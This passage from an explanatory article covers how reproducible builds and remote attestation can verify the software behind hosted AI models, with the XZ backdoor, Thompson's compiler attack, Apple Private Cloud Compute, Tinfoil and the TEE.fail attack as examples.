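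The malicious releases in March had no matching version on GitHub, so a rebuilder would have had nothing to build. A missing match is an ambiguous warning, though, because OSS Rebuild couldn't identify a commit for 958 of the releases in Dietrich and White's sample, about 9%.

### When every rebuilder gets the same malware

In the XZ attack, the official release archives contained the malicious code. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful changes to the XZ compression project for about two years and become one of its maintainers, then published versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 in February and March 2024.

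The attacker hid the malicious machine code in XZ's public repository, inside files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was only in the release archive, from which Linux distributions usually build their packages. When a distribution built XZ for common 64-bit processors, the script extracted the hidden code and linked it into the compression library.

Two honest rebuilders who started from that archive would both have run the script, and their files could have matched while containing the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but archives of this type often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone would have alarmed few people. The attacker was a maintainer and could also have added the script to the repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that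 SSH logins took about half a second longer than usual.

Build tools can cause the same problem. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described how a malicious compiler could insert a backdoor into programs and into new versions of itself, while the source code of both the program and the compiler looked clean. Rebuilders who all used that compiler would get the same infected files.

One remedy, called diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an unrelated supplier. A tester compiles the first compiler's source code with the second one, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the first compiler hasn't been tampered with and its builds are reproducible, the final file should match the one the first compiler produces from its own source. Outsiders can't do this with nvcc because NVIDIA doesn't publish the compiler's full source.

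cuBLAS and cuDNN limit a rebuild in the same way. Every rebuilder downloads the same finished files from NVIDIA, so if one of them contained a backdoor, all the rebuilt images would contain it too. Matching hashes would show only that NVIDIA had given everyone the same file.

### Checking a server from a distance

A rebuild can verify a file, but the users of a hosted model can't see which file the operator actually runs. Remote attestation addresses this with a signed report from the server's hardware:

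1. As the server starts a protected virtual machine, the processor calculates a hash of the software that it loads, called a measurement.
2. A user's program sends the server a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs a report with the measurement, the random number and a fingerprint of the server's encryption key.
4. The user's program checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the expected value.
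5. If both checks pass, it encrypts the prompt so that only that virtual machine can read it.

Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs can produce a similar report about their own firmware and settings and encrypt the data they exchange with the processor.

The measurement directly covers only what the processor loads at startup. It can cover the container image and the model's weights only if the startup software contains their hashes and refuses any files that don't match. The report also can't show a later break-in. If an attacker used February's video flaw to take over an attested vLLM 0.14.0 server, the server would keep producing valid reports, because the software it started with hadn't changed.

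Step 4 depends on where the expected value comes from. If the operator only publishes a hash, a user can confirm that the server runs the software behind that hash, but not what that software does with a prompt. With a reproducible build, outsiders could calculate the hash from source code they had read. Without one, they need other evidence, and two existing services offer different kinds.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI requests that are too large for a phone or laptop. A user's device sends a request only to servers whose software measurements appear in a public log that Apple can add to but can't quietly rewrite. Apple publishes the software images behind those measurements and tools for researchers to run them on a Mac. It has released the source code of only some security components, so researchers have to study most of the system as machine code.

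Tinfoil, a company that runs open-weight models on NVIDIA GPUs, publishes its server code and configuration on GitHub. GitHub's build service calculates the server's expected measurement and records it in Sigstore's public log. Tinfoil's client software compares the running server with that record.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Tinfoil |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can inspect | the complete software images, and source code for some components | Tinfoil's source code, its configuration and its build records |
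| What they can rebuild | little, because most of the source is private | Tinfoil's own code, but not NVIDIA's closed libraries and firmware |
| What links the hash to the software | the published image itself | a signed record from GitHub's build service |
| Whom they must trust | Apple, for the chips, the software and the build | AMD or Intel, NVIDIA, GitHub and the suppliers of any ready-made packages |

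Apple gives researchers the exact software that runs, but specialists need a long time to find a well-hidden function in machine code. Tinfoil's code is much easier to read, but its build record is the weak point. Someone who took over the release workflow, as the attacker did at LiteLLM, could obtain a valid record for malicious software. An independent rebuild could expose that, at least for the parts with public source code.

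Both approaches fail if someone can extract the hardware's signing keys. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described the TEE.fail attack. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. An operator with such a key could forge a report for software that the server isn't running. The attack requires physical access to a server, which the operator and the data centre's staff have.
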